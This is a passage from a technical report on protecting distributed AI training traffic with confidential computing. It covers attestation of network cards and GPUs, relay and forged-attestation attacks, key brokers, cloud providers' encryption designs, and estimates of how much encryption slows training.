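If the server doesn't support TDISP, the virtual machine could open an SPDM session with the card and send the traffic key as an encrypted message. The host would carry the message but could not read it. The card's firmware would need a command for receiving traffic keys, and SPDM leaves such commands to each manufacturer. No public document from NVIDIA appears to describe such a command for the IPsec or PSP keys in NVIDIA's network cards.

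A network card encrypts only the packets that match its rules, so keeping the key secret is not enough to protect the traffic. On a shared card, the host often controls the internal switch that applies those rules. It could delete the encryption rule, so that gradients go out unencrypted, or add a rule that copies packets before encryption. The card's firmware therefore has to reserve control of the job's rules for the virtual machine that created them, refuse to reveal stored keys, and drop any RDMA packet that matches no encryption rule. The card's signed measurements must cover these settings so that the broker can check them. On a DPU, the measurements must also cover any operator software that can change the rules.

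Encrypting on the GPU would avoid this step. The virtual machine and the GPU already share session keys, so the virtual machine could use them to send the traffic key securely to the GPU, and the network card would never need it.

### Is the card really in this machine?

A card's certificate shows that the card is genuine but not where it is. The host carries messages between the virtual machine and its devices, so it could mount a relay attack by forwarding them to a genuine card in another server. The signature would be valid, so the virtual machine would send the traffic key to the distant card. Even if that card never revealed the key, it would decrypt packets for its own server, where the operator could read them.

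In a substitution attack, the attacker swaps one component for another. For example, a server could present an approved card during attestation and then send its traffic through a card with altered firmware.

Measuring the card's response time would not reliably expose a relay. If a card takes several milliseconds to produce a signature, that time could easily vary by a millisecond in normal operation, which is long enough for a signal to travel through optical fibre to a server 100 kilometres away and back.

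IDE, which encrypts the PCIe connection, is a better solution because the card receives its PCIe keys in the same session in which it proves its identity. A different card in that slot would lack the keys, so the CPU would reject its packets. Someone could still use an extension cable to move the approved card outside the server's case, but the virtual machine would be communicating with the same card it had checked.

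GPUs have a similar problem. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) forged the CPU's report, which let them pass off a GPU attestation from another computer as their own. In the protocol above, the virtual machine's measured software checks the GPU and includes the result in its own report, so the broker relies on that software to check the right GPU. If the CPU's report is false, nothing connects the GPU's evidence to the machine. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) likewise explains that the GPU's protection cannot work without a confidential virtual machine on the CPU.

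Without IDE, the customer can rely on an inventory in which trusted staff record the CPUs, GPUs and cards they install in each server. The broker rejects any other combination. However, the inventory would not show later changes to the wiring, and it would stop a relay between two listed servers only if the evidence identified each card.

*Proof of Cloud* (2025) uses a TPM (a security chip or a virtual version of one) to tie a virtual machine's report to a particular server. This counters attacks that combine evidence from different machines. According to Rezabek (2026), Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure already provide some signals of this kind. Rezabek's design relies on the cloud provider to protect the hardware physically and to issue correct certificates, so it would not stop a provider that tampered with its own servers.

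In the abstract for a talk on 23 June 2026, NVIDIA engineers Nertney and Gilson (2026) listed binding separate components, to prevent relay and substitution attacks, among the standards challenges they had encountered. They also listed inconsistent implementations and gaps in the standards for attestation policies.

The planned topics in the same abstract included "NVIDIA's multi-node solution for CC" (confidential computing) and the attestation of dozens of GPUs, CPUs and NVLink switches as one system in Vera Rubin NVL72. The abstract gives no details of the multi-node design and does not mention network cards or encryption between racks. It shows that NVIDIA had a design to present, but not whether that design ties network keys to attested machines.

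### Checking each other or asking a broker

Nodes can also check each other's evidence without a broker. In attested TLS, a node sends its attestation evidence with its certificate, or just after the connection opens. This suits PSP, whose software already needs a secure connection to pass keys between nodes. IKEv2 can work similarly if each node signs with a key whose hash appears in its CPU report.

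The evidence has to be tied to the connection, or an attacker could relay it. A fake node could open one connection to the victim and another to a genuine node, then forward the genuine node's evidence. Krishnan, in a draft submitted to the IETF, proposes binding attestation to the connection with a TLS exporter, a function that lets both ends calculate the same value from the connection's secrets. The fake node's two connections have different secrets, so they produce different values. If the genuine node includes its value in the evidence, the victim can see that it differs from the victim's own. The draft also proposes a way to show that a program is running on the attested machine, but it covers software in general and does not deal with keys in network cards.

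Pairwise checks take little CPU time even in a large cluster. A node with eight GPUs and eight cards has 17 reports, including the CPU's. If each takes five milliseconds to verify, one node could check the other 1,249 nodes of a 10,000-card cluster in under two minutes of CPU time. A broker could check all 1,250 nodes in about the same time. It is harder to keep the same current policy on every node and to notify all of them when a machine is compromised.

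*Careful Whisper* (2025) reduces the number of checks by letting nodes share what they have learned about other nodes. In its simulations, trust spread faster and more widely than with direct checks, and under ideal conditions communication grew only in proportion to the number of nodes. But a compromised node that others trust could vouch for an impostor. A training cluster has a fixed list of members and usually a central scheduler, so it needs this method less than a network whose members change constantly.

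#### A worked example from storage

The closest published design to the full protocol, *sNVMe-oF* (Chrapek, Orenbach and colleagues, 2025), protects storage traffic. It was developed by researchers at ETH Zurich and NVIDIA and places encryption in a BlueField-3 DPU. The virtual machine attests the DPU in its own server. That DPU and the storage servers then attest one another, and a broker gives the DPU its keys.

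The DPU can carry out its remote checks when it starts up and keep the connections open. A new virtual machine then has to check only its own DPU. The broker keeps the customer's master key and sends out a separate key for each drive, calculated as

drive key = HMAC(master key, drive identifier)

HMAC is a keyed hash, so nobody can recover the master key from a drive key. The broker also gives each DPU its own range of counter values, so two DPUs never use the same nonce with the same key. A network key broker could use both methods.

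On a 100 Gb/s link, the protection reduced throughput for large reads by 1 to 2% and added about 9 microseconds of delay. These results do not cover the hardest step, which is securing the connection between the virtual machine and the DPU. Chrapek and colleagues suggest TDISP for this, but the processor in their test server, an AMD EPYC 7313P, predates AMD's support for it. The design also makes each DPU responsible for checking the rest of the system, so a compromised DPU could accept a false storage server.

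### TNIC, a small trusted core in the card

Giantsidi, Pritzi and colleagues (2025), in *TNIC*, put the trusted part in the network card and treat the server's CPU as untrusted. They built their card on an FPGA with 100 Gb/s ports, and added a small circuit between the PCIe connection and the part that handles RoCE. For each outgoing message, the circuit computes

tag = HMAC(session key, message ‖ counter ‖ card identifier)

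The receiving card recomputes the tag and checks that the counter has the next expected value. These checks stop a compromised server from forging another card's messages, replaying old ones or sending messages out of order. Each message has its own counter value, so a server cannot send two versions of the same message to different nodes without detection.

TNIC attests the card before sending it keys. The manufacturer stores a secret hardware key in each card. When the card starts, its firmware loads a small control program, generates a key pair for it, and uses the hardware key to sign the program's measurement and public key. The company that supplies the card's circuit design sends a random number and checks the signed reply. It then sends the session keys and the design over a TLS connection that ends in the control program, so the host carries only encrypted data.

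The team checked the protocol with Tamarin, a program that analyzes every sequence of steps an attacker could cause. Tamarin proved that when the supplier completes attestation, the card has reached the expected state. It also proved that every accepted message came from a genuine card, and that receivers accept messages in order, without gaps or duplicates. These proofs apply to a model of the protocol, so a mistake in the FPGA's code could still break the protocol.

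The trusted circuit has 2,114 lines of code. Giantsidi and colleagues compared it with systems that run whole applications in confidential virtual machines. Those systems have about 2.3 million lines of trusted code, almost all of it in the operating system.

Computing a tag for a short message took 23 microseconds, including 16 to move data to and from the card. That was at least twice as fast as the same operation in a CPU's trusted execution environment. But sending a message took 3 to 20 times as long as it did with unprotected RDMA on the same type of FPGA. The delay grew with message size because HMAC has to process a message in sequence.

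For complete applications, the paper also reports up to six times the throughput of CPU-based designs. Those tests ran on ordinary network cards with added delays to imitate TNIC, because the team did not have enough FPGA cards. The figure is therefore an estimate of the real hardware's performance.

TNIC does not fit a confidential training cluster as it stands. It authenticates messages without encrypting them, so an eavesdropper could read the gradients. It supports at most 32 connections on the FPGA that Giantsidi and colleagues used. It also provides no evidence about the host machine, and they acknowledge that an attacker could change data on PCIe before the card tags it. Its method of delivering keys would still be useful in a card that encrypted traffic with AES-GCM and was attached to the virtual machine through TDISP.

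| Approach | Who checks the evidence | Who learns the traffic keys | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attested TLS or IKEv2 | Every node | The two nodes | Policy changes must reach every node |
| Broker that sends traffic keys | Broker | Broker and admitted nodes | A compromised broker exposes the whole job |
| Broker that signs certificates | Broker | The communicating nodes | A compromised broker can admit impostors |
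| Trusted core in the card, as in TNIC | Supplier of the card's design | Supplier and cards | The server behind the card remains unchecked |

For a large training job, a broker that signs short-lived certificates is the best compromise. It keeps the policy in one place, and an attacker who stole the broker's signing key could not use it to decrypt traffic recorded earlier. All the approaches except TNIC still need a safe path from the virtual machine to its card.

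### What Apple has documented

Apple's Private Cloud Compute answers users' AI requests on attested servers. *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, published in June 2026, describes how Apple extended the service to Google Cloud servers with Intel TDX processors and NVIDIA GPUs. Apple keeps attested keys in a separate confidential virtual machine that receives no outside input, so a flaw in the software that handles requests would not directly expose the keys. Although the service does not train models, a training node could protect its private key in the same way.

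Apple also keeps a permanent record of all the Google Cloud hardware in the service. For components that could leak user data, Apple requires attestation from at least two independent manufacturers.

Some Private Cloud Compute nodes check other nodes on behalf of a user's device. Apple calls this "transitive trust" on the contents page of its security guide, as recorded by the document-tracking site ConductAtlas. The page does not describe the protocol, and Apple's June post does not explain how the Google Cloud servers protect traffic among themselves. Private Cloud Compute is therefore evidence that attestation can work in a large service, but not that anyone has tied keys in network cards to attested machines.

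### When attackers can forge the evidence

The node-admission protocol fails if an attacker can sign false CPU reports. The attacker could use an unprotected computer to generate a key pair and put its hash in a forged report. Every check would pass, so the broker would send the attacker the traffic key.

Chuang and colleagues extracted an Intel attestation key from a fully updated server by placing a probe between its processor and its DDR5 memory. The processor's memory encryption always turns the same data at the same address into the same encrypted form, and the team used the resulting patterns to recover the key. With it, they could sign attestation reports for software running without any protection. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, one forged report contained nonsensical measurements and still passed at Intel's highest trust level.

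The team also extracted an application's signing key from a confidential virtual machine on a recent AMD processor. This was not AMD's attestation key, but a broker's certificate would rely on a similar application key in each training node.

WireTap and Battering RAM, two other physical attacks from 2025, also used a device on the memory connection. As SecurityWeek reported, they worked only on older DDR4 memory.

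Intel lists its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and Xeon 6 as affected in its security notice *TEE.fail* (2025), and repeats that it does not aim to protect against physical attacks of this kind. AMD takes the same position and plans no mitigations, according to The Hacker News (2025). Chuang and colleagues report that Intel cannot change the memory encryption with a microcode update, so a full fix would require new hardware.

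A fake node admitted with a forged report could do as much damage as any compromised member of the job. Even if each pair of nodes had its own key, the fake node could receive all the weights that its ZeRO-3 group shares.

Chuang and colleagues recommend accepting only processors known to be in secure places. A key stolen from a processor elsewhere would then be useless. This is practical for a training cluster, because a list covering 1,250 nodes with two processors each has only 2,500 entries. The list would not stop a data-centre insider who attacked one of the approved machines, so the customer would still depend on locks, cameras and inspections.

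*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes BadFuse, a software-only attack on AMD's EPYC Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP. AMD gives each firmware version its own attestation key so that an attacker who breaks an old version cannot pretend to run a newer one. BadFuse uses a flaw in outdated firmware to extract the secret from which the processor derives those keys. An attestation report showing current firmware is therefore no longer reliable on Milan, and a broker with a strict policy should reject Milan processors.

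### Changes after the check

An attestation report describes a machine at one moment, but a training run can last for months, and the machine could change in that time. Some hardware prevents such changes. On NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, nothing can modify the firmware after it loads until the next reset, according to Nertney and Mandakolathur. The broker can therefore require new evidence after each reset. For network cards, TDISP has an option that blocks firmware updates while the card is assigned to a virtual machine. A card without this protection should erase its traffic keys before it accepts new firmware.

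Software in the virtual machine is harder to control, because the initial measurement does not cover programs loaded later. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* addresses this by excluding any mechanism that could load additional software to give staff more access. A training customer could likewise use a fixed image with no remote login. But an attacker could exploit a flaw in an approved program without changing any measurement, and a new report would then not reveal the attack.

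Regular checks take little computing time. At the earlier rate of five milliseconds per report, a broker that rechecked 1,250 nodes every half hour would use about 6% of one CPU core. It could issue certificates that expire after an hour, so a node that failed a check would soon be unable to open new connections. Existing connections also need an expiry time, because nodes normally check certificates only when they connect.

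To revoke a node during a run, the broker must reject its future requests, and the other nodes must stop accepting the keys it already holds. Under IPsec, they must delete their security associations with it. Under PSP, they must stop accepting the sending keys they gave it, which may mean replacing their own device keys early. In an Ultra Ethernet domain, every remaining card needs a new key unrelated to the old one. The job would normally stop and, once the node is replaced, continue from its last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model and training state.

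Revocation cannot recover data that has already leaked. At 400 Gb/s, the 200 GB of weights in a 100-billion-parameter model take four seconds to reach a compromised node. Faster revocation mainly protects later versions of the model and training data that the node has not yet received.

A newly discovered flaw in a processor or card is more disruptive because it can affect every node at once. If the broker rejected all of them immediately, the run would stop, so the customer should decide beforehand which flaws justify that. A flaw that a hypervisor can exploit remotely might require an immediate stop, while one that needs physical access might allow time to save a checkpoint, update the nodes in groups and attest each one again.

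## Whom does the encryption protect against if the cloud provider holds the keys?

If the cloud provider holds the keys, network encryption protects a tenant from cable taps and other tenants, but not from the provider. AWS and Google already encrypt much of the traffic in their data centres with keys they hold, and NVIDIA's design for Rubin racks gives the provider full control of the network cards. A confidential tenant needs encryption that the provider cannot undo. Without new hardware, the only way to get it is to encrypt data before it reaches the provider's network card, which is too slow for full-speed training unless the GPU can do the encryption.

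### AWS Nitro

In AWS servers, the main board runs the customer's software, while Nitro Cards, which AWS designs and programs, connect the board to the network and storage. AWS's *Data protection in Amazon EC2* states that many types of instance (a rented server) use Nitro hardware to automatically encrypt traffic to other instances. The cards use an authenticated cipher with 256-bit keys, and AWS reports no effect on network performance.

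Both instances must be in the same region, and in either the same private network or directly linked ones. The traffic must also not pass through a virtual device such as a load balancer. A training cluster would normally meet these conditions. The instance types AWS supports include GPU servers from the P4d to the P6-B300 and P6e-GB200, and several with its own Trainium chips.

Training jobs on AWS typically use the Elastic Fabric Adapter (EFA), which bypasses the operating system much as RDMA does. AWS's *Data protection*, part of a guide to high-performance computing, says the network cards automatically encrypt EFA traffic between members of a cluster. Gradients sent between the listed GPU instances should therefore be unreadable on the cables and in the switches.

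According to AWS's *The components of the Nitro System*, the network keys exist in readable form only in the cards' protected memory, where neither AWS staff nor customers' code can reach them. AWS does not explain in that document how two cards agree on a key. The gradients are readable in both the server and the card unless the customer has already encrypted them.

This design protects well against a rogue employee, but much less well against AWS as a company. AWS writes and signs the cards' firmware, and can update it while customers' jobs are running with almost no visible effect. The company could therefore install firmware that leaks keys, by choice or under a government order. A key is only 32 bytes, so the firmware could hide it in a few packets, and anyone who had recorded the encrypted traffic could then use the key to decrypt it.

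Customers can check some of AWS's claims. AWS's *Introducing VPC encryption controls* describes a log that marks each traffic flow as unencrypted, encrypted by Nitro, encrypted by the customer with TLS, or both. In its example, the log marks web traffic from a newer instance as encrypted by Nitro and traffic from an older type as unencrypted. An enforcement mode can block unencrypted traffic. The log helps customers find configuration mistakes, but AWS produces it, so it can't rule out misconduct by AWS. The example uses ordinary web traffic, so it doesn't show whether the log covers EFA.

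AWS also offers attestation through NitroTPM, its version of a TPM security chip. AWS says this proves what software, drivers and boot process the instance uses, a list that does not include the Nitro Card's firmware.

For the rest of the system, customers depend on outside review and AWS's promises. In the talk *Overview of the AWS Nitro System*, AWS vice president Wilson (2026) cites a 2023 review by the security firm NCC Group and a ban on operator access in AWS's service terms. Wilson also presents the Nitro Isolation Engine, which keeps virtual machines apart and comes with 330,000 lines of machine-checked proof. The proof covers information leaking between virtual machines but not the network card, and a customer would still need evidence that a particular server runs the proven code.

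### Google's PSP and Falcon

Google developed PSP after years of encrypting traffic in software, which it says took about 0.7% of its processing power. It now uses PSP within and between its data centres wherever its servers have suitable network cards.

According to Google Cloud's paper on encryption in transit, last updated in April 2025, each pair of physical hosts agrees on a session key for traffic between virtual machines. They do this over a channel protected by ALTS, Google's internal system for authentication and encryption. Google's certificate authority issues the ALTS certificates, and the hosts replace the session keys periodically. Google's machines, not the tenant's, therefore hold the keys.

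Google Cloud argues that this encryption removes the need to trust the lower layers of the network. The tenant no longer has to trust the cables and switches, but still has to trust the hosts and the cards. In Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google*, Google's offload processors handle the encryption, but Google relies on confidential computing to protect tenants from its own administrators.

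It is less clear whether Google encrypts traffic between GPUs. Google Cloud says that its clustered GPU machines send general traffic through Google's Titanium cards, but send traffic between GPUs over RoCE through separate NVIDIA cards. In the paper on encryption, Google promises to protect customer data within its networks, with a few exceptions that include NVLink and the links between its TPU chips, but not RoCE. Read literally, the promise covers gradients sent between GPU nodes. However, Google Cloud's *RDMA network profiles*, which describes the RoCE networks in detail, does not mention encryption.

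Tenants cannot easily check whether Google encrypts this traffic, because they have no access to the switches or cables. Until Google states explicitly that it does, a cautious tenant should assume the traffic is readable.

Falcon, Google's newer hardware transport, suits PSP better than RoCE does. It spreads packets over several paths, accepts them out of order and tracks which ones have arrived, and PSP can decrypt packets in any order. *Falcon* (Singhvi, Dukkipati and colleagues, 2025) describes a 200 Gb/s card that can encrypt each connection with PSP or IPsec. A talk abstract from Netdev, a Linux networking conference, goes further and describes encryption as a standard part of Falcon.

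Falcon does not currently protect GPU training on Google Cloud, because Google offers Falcon networks only for its H4D and Z4M instances. Its RDMA-equipped GPU instances, from the A3 Ultra to the A5X, use RoCE.

### NVIDIA BlueField Astra

NVIDIA announced BlueField Astra in January 2026 as a way for cloud providers to manage the training network in Vera Rubin NVL72 racks. NVIDIA describes a dedicated connection from the BlueField-4 DPU to each ConnectX-9 card. The provider's software runs on the DPU and uses this connection to configure and monitor the cards without going through the server's main processors. Tenants can send data through the cards but cannot access their management functions. NVIDIA's datasheet limits Astra to "select" Rubin platforms.

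The gradients do not need to pass through the DPU, but its control of the card's rules would be enough to expose them.

NVIDIA's announcement does not mention encryption keys. The ConnectX-9 can encrypt with IPsec or PSP. Installing a key is normally a management task, so the provider's DPU would probably install it. The announcement also doesn't describe a way for a tenant to attest the DPU or inspect its rules. NVIDIA promises clearer audit trails, but these are for the provider.

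| System | Who creates the keys | Where data is readable | What a tenant can verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Nitro | AWS's cards, by a method AWS does not describe | Server and Nitro Card | Software on its own instance; AWS's own encryption log |
| Google, ordinary traffic between virtual machines | Google's hosts, using Google's certificates | Server and Google's encryption hardware | Its own virtual machine, if confidential |
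| Google, RoCE traffic between GPUs | Not stated | Server and NVIDIA card, possibly also the network | No encryption status that Google documents |
| BlueField Astra | Not stated, probably the provider's DPU | Server and ConnectX-9, plus the network if encryption is off | No method that NVIDIA describes |

### Why the provider wants control of the card

Providers have good reasons to keep tenants away from the network card's settings, especially on bare-metal servers. A bare-metal tenant rents the whole machine, with no hypervisor to restrict its software. A tenant that could configure the card might join another tenant's network or flood it with traffic. Google Cloud describes an attack in which a bare-metal tenant searches the server for a vulnerable component, hides malicious code in it and waits for the next tenant. AWS prevents one form of this attack with a chip that stops the main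 processors from changing firmware.

Smaller providers depend on the card too. Zadara's *GPU Networks Overview* describes a cloud that gives each tenant its own routing tables and wraps its traffic in VXLAN, which labels packets with a network number. A BlueField-3 card in each server restricts the tenant's GPUs to their assigned network. These measures separate tenants but do not encrypt their traffic.

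A confidential tenant also benefits from this isolation, which helps keep a previous customer's malicious code out of its server. But the tenant cannot let the provider control a card that holds its keys. Admitting the card through TDISP would increase the risk, because a provider that wrote the firmware could then use the card to reach the confidential virtual machine's private memory.

The conflict extends to monitoring. According to WWT, a company that builds computer systems for businesses, NVIDIA's Argus software on the DPU examines parts of the server's operating-system memory to detect problems. Confidential computing should block this access, so a provider that relies on Argus would no longer be able to see what is happening inside the machine.

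NVIDIA's Confidential Bare Metal makes the problem more pressing, because the provider must rely on the card to isolate customers who chose the service to keep the provider out.

### An attested DPU with published firmware

As a compromise, the provider could keep running the DPU but publish its firmware. Anyone could then inspect the code and calculate its measurement, and the tenant's key broker would release keys only to DPUs that reported that measurement. The firmware would accept the provider's isolation rules but reject commands to reveal keys or turn off encryption.

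The value of the attestation depends on who made the card. NVIDIA issues the certificates for a BlueField, so a cloud provider could not forge the card's attestation without extracting a key or getting NVIDIA's help. AWS designs the hardware and firmware of its Nitro Cards. If it also controlled their attestation keys, it could sign a false report, and publishing the firmware would do little to prove what a particular card is running.

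The amount of software is also a problem. Under Astra, the DPU runs services for networking, storage, monitoring and device management. The tenant has to trust every service that can reach the keys or change the encryption rules, even if the code is public.

AWS can currently replace Nitro firmware without its customers noticing. With attested firmware, the card would have to erase its keys before running a new version, and the tenant would have to approve that version before the card got new keys. An urgent security fix could therefore interrupt a training run. To avoid this, the provider could publish each update early enough for tenants to approve it before the card installed it.

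### A card split between provider and tenant

A better design would divide the card between the tenant and the provider. The tenant's part would hold the keys, run RDMA and encrypt the packets. It would pass only encrypted packets to the provider's part, which would add the tenant's network number, limit the tenant's traffic and block forbidden destinations. The provider's part would also check the network number on each incoming packet before passing the packet, still encrypted, to the tenant's part.

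A provider can keep tenants apart without reading their gradients, because it needs only the addresses, which IPsec, PSP and TSS already leave readable. Wrapping PSP packets in VXLAN would bring the two protocols' combined overhead to 90 bytes per packet, or about 2.1% of link capacity for full RoCE packets. VXLAN accounts for 50 of those bytes, and many clouds already use it.

Astra separates moving data from managing the card, and gives all the management to the provider. A split card would also have to divide the management functions. The DPU could still set the network number and speed limit, but only the tenant's confidential virtual machine could install keys or change encryption rules.

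The boundary would have to be in hardware, with separate memory for the tenant's keys and no debugging port that would let the provider read it. The tenant would also need to attest its part of the card. The card would erase the keys and restore known firmware between tenants. TDISP could help, because it can admit one virtual device on a card and lock its settings. But the tenant would still have to trust the manufacturer to keep its part separate from the provider's.

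No public document from AWS, Google or NVIDIA appears to describe a training card that is divided in this way.

### Tenant encryption beneath the provider's

A tenant can also encrypt its own data and let the provider encrypt it again. The provider then handles only encrypted data while keeping full control of the card. AWS's log has a category for traffic that both the customer and Nitro have encrypted, and Google Cloud tells customers they can add IPsec.

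Bandwidth would not prevent the tenant from using IPsec inside Google's PSP, because the two protocols together would add 76 bytes to a full RoCE packet, or about 1.8% of link capacity. Google recommends a maximum packet size of 8,896 bytes for its RDMA networks, which leaves plenty of room for the extra bytes.

It is hard to find something other than the provider's network card to do the encryption. IPsec for RDMA runs on that card, so using it would give the keys back to the provider. Encrypting on the CPUs would take roughly 160 cores for an eight-GPU Hopper server, as estimated earlier. Encrypting on the GPUs would avoid both problems, but NVIDIA would have to support it.

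Jobs that send less data could use this method now. A company fine-tuning a model on a few nodes, for example, might have enough spare CPU capacity or accept a slower run. Large training runs would need either encryption on the GPU, which protects best against the provider, or a split card, which would probably interfere less with training.

### A laboratory that owns its cluster

An AI laboratory that owns its cluster is also the operator, so it does not need to exclude the operator. Its main adversary is an insider, such as a technician, engineer or contractor. Google Cloud's list of threats to its own data centres includes an insider who taps an Ethernet cable and one who gains full control of a network switch. If the laboratory's network cards encrypt traffic end to end, neither insider can read the gradients.

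Designs like Nitro therefore suit such a laboratory better than a confidential tenant, who worries that AWS as a company could change the firmware. The laboratory trusts itself as an organisation, but not every employee. It can copy AWS's rule that no operator may log in to the machines or read the keys, and use Astra to keep the card's settings away from anyone who breaks into a training server.

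The greatest risk then comes from the people who run the key broker, configure the DPUs and approve software updates. One of them could admit a fake node or turn off encryption without touching a cable. Google requires more than one person to approve sensitive administrative actions, so one stolen or misused account is not enough to carry them out. A laboratory could apply the same rule to key releases, changes to encryption settings and new firmware, and keep the logs where those administrators cannot edit them.

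Confidential computing would still add a barrier, because an administrator with full access to an ordinary server could copy the weights from its memory. But the laboratory could start with encryption in its network cards and add confidential machines later, whereas a tenant that distrusts its provider needs both from the start.

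## How much training speed does encrypted networking cost?

If the network card encrypts the traffic and can still read GPU memory directly, encryption should slow training by well under 1%. If the data has to pass through the confidential virtual machine, each training step could take 1.2 to 3 times as long. These are estimates, because nobody appears to have published measurements of a large training job on several confidential GPU nodes. The published training tests cover single machines, where GPUs exchange data over NVLink rather than the network between nodes.

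### A simple model of step time

In each training step, the GPUs compute and communicate, and they can do some of both at once. During the backward pass, a GPU finishes the gradients of the last layers first and can send them while it computes the rest. Therefore

step time = computation + communication − overlap

where the overlap is the time the GPUs spend doing both. For gradients, it cannot be longer than the exchange itself or the backward pass. Encryption that lengthens the exchange costs nothing while the extra time still fits behind the backward pass. Beyond that point, every extra second of communication adds a second to the step.

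The time for a ring all-reduce is the number of bytes each GPU sends, divided by its bandwidth:

exchange time = 2 × (N − 1)/N × D / B

Here N is the number of GPUs in the ring, D is the amount of gradient data each GPU holds, and B is each GPU's bandwidth in one direction. The formula leaves out fixed delays per message, which matter when messages are small.

### One exchange in three designs

Consider a model with 70 billion parameters and 16-bit gradients, which take up 140 GB. The cluster has 128 nodes with eight GPUs each, and each GPU has its own 400 Gb/s port, or 50 GB/s. Tensor parallelism splits the model among the eight GPUs of a node, so each holds 17.5 GB of gradients and exchanges them with its counterparts in the other 127 nodes. Eight rings run side by side, and each takes

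2 × 127/128 × 17.5 GB / 50 GB/s ≈ 0.69 seconds

Packet headers raise this to 0.71 seconds.

Training needs about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. If a step covers 4 million tokens and each GPU sustains 400 trillion operations per second, a reasonable assumption for an H100, the computation takes 4.1 seconds. The backward pass takes about two-thirds of that time, so at most 2.7 seconds of communication can overlap with it.

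#### Encryption in the card, with the direct path

IPsec or PSP would add 6 or 7 milliseconds to the exchange. That is about 1% of the exchange time and 0.1% of the whole training step, even if communication doesn't overlap with computation.

This assumes the card encrypts at line rate, which is unproven at 400 Gb/s. If the card fell as far short of line rate as the BlueField-2 did in Diamond's test, the exchange would take 0.80 seconds and the step would be at most 2% longer.

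The larger obstacle is the lack of a direct path between GPU memory and the network card. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* tested eight B200s with a 2026 driver and found that GPUDirect RDMA, which provides this path, was still blocked in confidential mode.

#### Staging through the confidential virtual machine

Measured transfer speeds between GPU and CPU differ widely. The B200 tests reached about 10 GB/s per GPU for large transfers. *Dissecting Performance Overheads of Confidential Computing on GPU-based Systems* (Yang, Sonji and Jog, ISPASS 2025) reports a peak of 3.03 GB/s on an H100. That test ran with CPUs locked at 2.1 GHz, where one core could encrypt only 3.36 GB/s with AES-GCM, compared with nearly 13.9 GB/s for a core in the B200 server.

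In the example, each GPU sends 34.7 GB and receives the same amount. If the path sustains the measured speed in both directions at once, and other CPU cores re-encrypt the data for the network without adding delay, the exchange takes 3.5 seconds at 10 GB/s and 11.5 seconds at 3.03 GB/s.

Those assumptions are optimistic. In the B200 tests, NVIDIA's software used only about one CPU core at a time to encrypt each GPU's traffic. If outgoing and incoming data have to share that core, the exchange takes 6.9 seconds even at the higher speed. Spare cores would not help without a change to the software, since transfers to the GPU slowed from 10.2 to 5.4 GB/s when the testers used 16 threads instead of one.

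Transfer speed also depends on the type of CPU memory. Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, tested a B300 server for Tinfoil, a company that runs AI models in confidential machines. Programmers normally use pinned memory, which the operating system keeps in a fixed place, because a GPU can read it directly. In confidential mode, however, pinned memory delivered only 4 to 11 GB/s, while ordinary memory delivered 15 GB/s. At 15 GB/s in both directions, the exchange would take 2.3 seconds.

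#### Encryption inside the GPU

No one has published speeds for a GPU that encrypts its own network traffic, but Blackwell's NVLink encryption is a rough guide. It slowed an all-reduce among four B200s from 185 to 156 GB/s, a 16% drop, although the paper lists it as 10%. If network encryption circuits caused the same percentage loss, the exchange would take 0.84 seconds. The loss would probably be smaller, because a network port is much slower than NVLink.

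Without such circuits, the GPU's general-purpose processors would have to encrypt and decrypt 69 GB per step. Based on the earlier estimate of table lookups, this would occupy the whole GPU for at least 0.14 seconds per step, during which it could not do any training computation.

| Design | Exchange | Step with no overlap | Step with up to 2.7 s of overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No encryption, direct path | 0.71 s | 4.8 s | 4.1 s |
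| Encryption in the card, direct path | 0.72 s | 4.8 s | 4.1 s |
| Staging, 10 GB/s in each direction | 3.5 s | 7.6 s | 4.8 s |
| Staging, 10 GB/s shared by both directions | 6.9 s | 11.0 s | 8.3 s |
| Staging, 3.03 GB/s in each direction | 11.5 s | 15.6 s | 12.8 s |
| Encryption in GPU circuits | 0.84 s | 4.9 s | 4.1 s |
| Encryption in GPU software, best case | 0.71 s | 4.9 s | 4.2 s |

The last column is too optimistic for staging. A program can normally start a copy from the GPU to the CPU and continue with other work while it runs. Verma and Drean found that in confidential mode, such a copy can block the program until it finishes. The GPU then waits for its next instructions, and much of the overlap between copying and other work is lost.

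### What tests on single machines have found

Experiments by Yang and colleagues suggest that confidential mode slows communication much more than computation. Copying data took 5.8 times as long on average, and starting a program on the GPU (a kernel launch) took 1.42 times as long. Once started, a program took only 0.48% longer to run, provided it didn't fetch data from CPU memory while running.

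The researchers also trained six image-recognition networks on small images. With 64 images per batch, confidential mode reduced throughput by 24% on average. With 1,024 per batch, the reduction was 7.3%, because the GPU did more work per batch relative to the fixed overhead. Each virtual machine had only one GPU, so the experiment involved no exchange of gradients, either within a machine or across a network.

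#### The data-parallel study

*Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found far larger slowdowns when GPUs exchanged encrypted gradients. With four GPUs, a training step took 8.68 times as long on average, and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019. With eight GPUs, a step took 16 times as long on average, and 81.8 times as long for GPT-2 XL.

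These tests emulated the encryption because NVIDIA had not released drivers for confidential training on several GPUs in one virtual machine. The team wrote its own GPU programs to encrypt and authenticate the traffic. It trained two ResNet image-recognition networks, two versions of the language model BERT and two of GPT-2, all with PyTorch's standard data-parallel software. The gradients travelled over NVLink inside one machine.

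The team traces the slowdown to the number of encryption operations. A ring of n GPUs takes 2(n − 1) rounds, and in each round a GPU encrypts one chunk and decrypts another. PyTorch also splits the gradient into buckets and runs a separate all-reduce for each. With k buckets, a GPU performs

4 × k × (n − 1)

operations per step. With four GPUs, that makes 60 for ResNet-50, which needs five all-reduces, and 1,704 for GPT-2 XL, which needs 142.

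The amount of data explains much less of the slowdown than the number of operations does. Going from two GPUs to four increases the bytes each GPU sends by half, but in the experiment the time added by encryption tripled, in line with the number of operations. Encryption made steps only 21% longer when GPT-2 XL was trained with sharded data parallelism on two GPUs. Sharding moves more data, but it needed just five large exchanges per step.

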